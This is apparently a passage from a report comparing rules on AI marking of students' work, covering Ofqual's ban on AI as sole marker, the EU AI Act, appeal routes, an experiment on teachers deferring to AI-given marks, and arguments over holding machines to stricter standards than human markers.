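Ofqual has a stricter rule, though it covers school and vocational qualifications and not medical degrees. In September 2023 it told the organisations that award these qualifications that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its regulations require human judgment in marking decisions, and that it considered the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency too high. Better evidence could answer the concern about risks, but the requirement for human judgment would remain unless Ofqual changed its rules, which define an assessor as "a person who undertakes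 marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications, one of the awarding organisations, explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* that the ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth. The ban appears to remain in place, as an Ofqual notice states that the "regulatory approach remains the same." BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reproduced the notice in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

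The ban may cover more than using AI as the sole marker. Joanna Williamson writes in her working paper that using AI as the primary marker would not comply either. On that reading, a system that marks every note and sends a fifth of them to a physician, as UT Southwestern's reportedly does, would not comply if Ofqual's rules applied to it. She also points to a rule that marking must take account of all the admissible evidence. With a neural network, an examiner can't know without further tests whether the mark reflects the whole answer or only its first half.

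Ofqual's 2024 policy doesn't count marking software as AI if it can't adapt beyond a marking scheme set out by human experts. The word matcher that researchers tried on Japanese residents' handovers fits this description. INCITE is harder to classify because physicians listed the findings but a regression set each finding's weight.

### How the rules compare

| Rules | Can a machine decide alone? | Evidence | Disclosure to candidates | Appeal |
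|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBME | Unclear, but people remain accountable | Research, validation and monitoring before use | Favours openness about the roles of AI and people | No procedure in its 2026 report |
| *Standards* and ITC/ATP guidelines | Yes, if the evidence and stakes justify it | Link to the construct, accuracy, fairness, continued review | Documentation, sometimes only in general terms | A process for errors, but no appeals procedure in the scoring guidelines |
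| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Not banned, but people must be able to override it | Representative data, documentation, declared accuracy | Deployers must inform the people affected | A right to an explanation of some decisions |
| Ofqual | No | More evidence needed before any change | No separate rule in its 2024 policy | Candidates can ask for a human review |

The rules differ on whether software may pass a student's note that no physician has read. Ofqual's rule would forbid this. The AI Act would allow it if a competent person oversaw the system, though EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the profession's guidance, whether it is acceptable would depend on the evidence. All of these rules are more permissive of software that only checks human marks, as e-rater did in the GRE, and Ofqual encourages research on that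 use.

No rule in the table sets a minimum agreement figure like those in the 2012 framework. This fits the principle that scores are valid only for a particular use, but it also lets an examination body claim compliance on weak evidence.

Telling students that AI scores their work affects that evidence. Joanna Williamson reports strong agreement among assessment experts that students should know. She also cites the 2012 framework's warning that students who know will probably adapt their writing, so results from students who didn't know may misrepresent how well the software scores. Most of the medical studies used old notes, essays or answers whose writers expected a human reader. Schools should tell students about the software, but they then have to check its scores again on answers students write afterwards.

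Appeals become harder when a machine has given the first mark. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told members of Parliament that students in important examinations should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He warned that the present system, which lets students request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. One difficulty is that the reviewer might be the first person to read the answer. The AI Act's right to an explanation would not solve this, because it covers the AI's role in a decision and the main reasons for that decision, but does not entitle anyone to a new mark.

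Medical students in England and Wales can complain to the universities' ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the OIA can't overrule academic judgment. The Wonkhe opinion article *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking could weaken this protection for universities. Academic judgment requires an expert to have looked at the work and formed a view, and the OIA can examine whether that happened, because it is a question of fact. In an earlier case, a business student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA reasonably gave more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detection tool. The account of a physician who had accepted a machine's score with one click would be much weaker. This is one commentator's reading of the law, but a medical school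 could easily prepare for such complaints by recording what its reviewers read and changed.

The body that accredits medical schools in the United States requires them to disclose the evidence behind a decision to hold back or dismiss a student, and to allow an appeal. A machine score that contributed to such a decision would presumably be part of that evidence.

### Whether human review works

Most of these rules rely on people to catch the machine's mistakes, but reviewers may defer to the machine. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were right. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system,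 then asked for the teacher's own mark.

When the work deserved 8, teachers' final marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had marked it and 1.6 points if they believed AI had. When the work deserved 2, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the error on harsh marks by 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the plain averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

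Even the smaller figure is a concern for schools that rely on physicians to raise low scores when the machine has marked too harshly. But the teachers' general failure to correct the mark mattered more than the label. Even when they believed a colleague had given the mark and had the right answers pointed out to them, they removed only a little over half of a three-point error. No group marked the exercise without seeing a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing one. The teachers also had only a €0.50 donation to charity at stake, and physicians deciding whether a student passes might be more careful.

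Reviewing a machine's mark takes less work than marking mainly because the reviewer doesn't think through the whole answer again. Joanna Williamson notes that there is no efficiency gain if a person properly reviews every response. Having a person and a machine mark in parallel keeps the machine's mark from influencing the person but doesn't save the person any work.

A school could instead have physicians mark only the borderline and failing notes and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the machine's scores. The saving would come from the notes that only the machine marks. Williamson sees a risk to fairness in such designs, because some students get a human mark and others a machine mark, and the two may reflect slightly different criteria. The school would also have to decide in advance what to do if the random sample revealed a machine error that nobody could explain, since the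 same fault might affect every note.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Supporters of machine marking object that unaided human markers rarely have to produce this kind of evidence. The e-Assessment Association, whose members include technology companies, makes this case in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. It points out that human markers get tired, mark inconsistently and drift over time, and argues that the question should never be whether AI is perfect. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of responses. That figure shows very little without the mark scale or the level of agreement between human markers on the same responses.

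Medical education provides better support for the objection. At Southern Illinois, professors sometimes agreed poorly on the same essays, and in several other studies the official grade came from a single unchecked marker. Some schools' own faculty would fail the standard those schools set for software. Human scores may also be opaque. In their preface, Yaneva and von Davier ask whether human scores are interpretable, or whether people and neural networks are both trained but imperfect ways of carrying out what a test's designers intended. If the latter is true, examiners can only monitor both for accuracy and consistency.

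Joanna Williamson describes the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply, which compares AI with the courts. A single judge may be biased or erratic, but legal institutions exist to limit the damage. Examination boards likewise train, standardise and monitor their markers, so a machine should be judged against that whole process, not against a single examiner. The reply is strong for the NBME's short answers, which had four markers each, but weak when one clinician grades a whole class alone.

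Another reason to require more evidence for a machine is that its errors can affect every student. If one of 20 physicians marks too harshly, about 5% of the notes get scores that are too low, and the school can spot the problem by comparing the physicians' averages. If the school's only scoring system is too harsh, every note gets a score that is too low, and there is no other marker to compare it with. Uniform harshness is easier to correct, though, than harshness that affects only the students assigned to one physician. The school could address both problems by having the physicians mark the fixed set of answers it keeps for testing its software, which would show how accurate each physician was and how the software compared.
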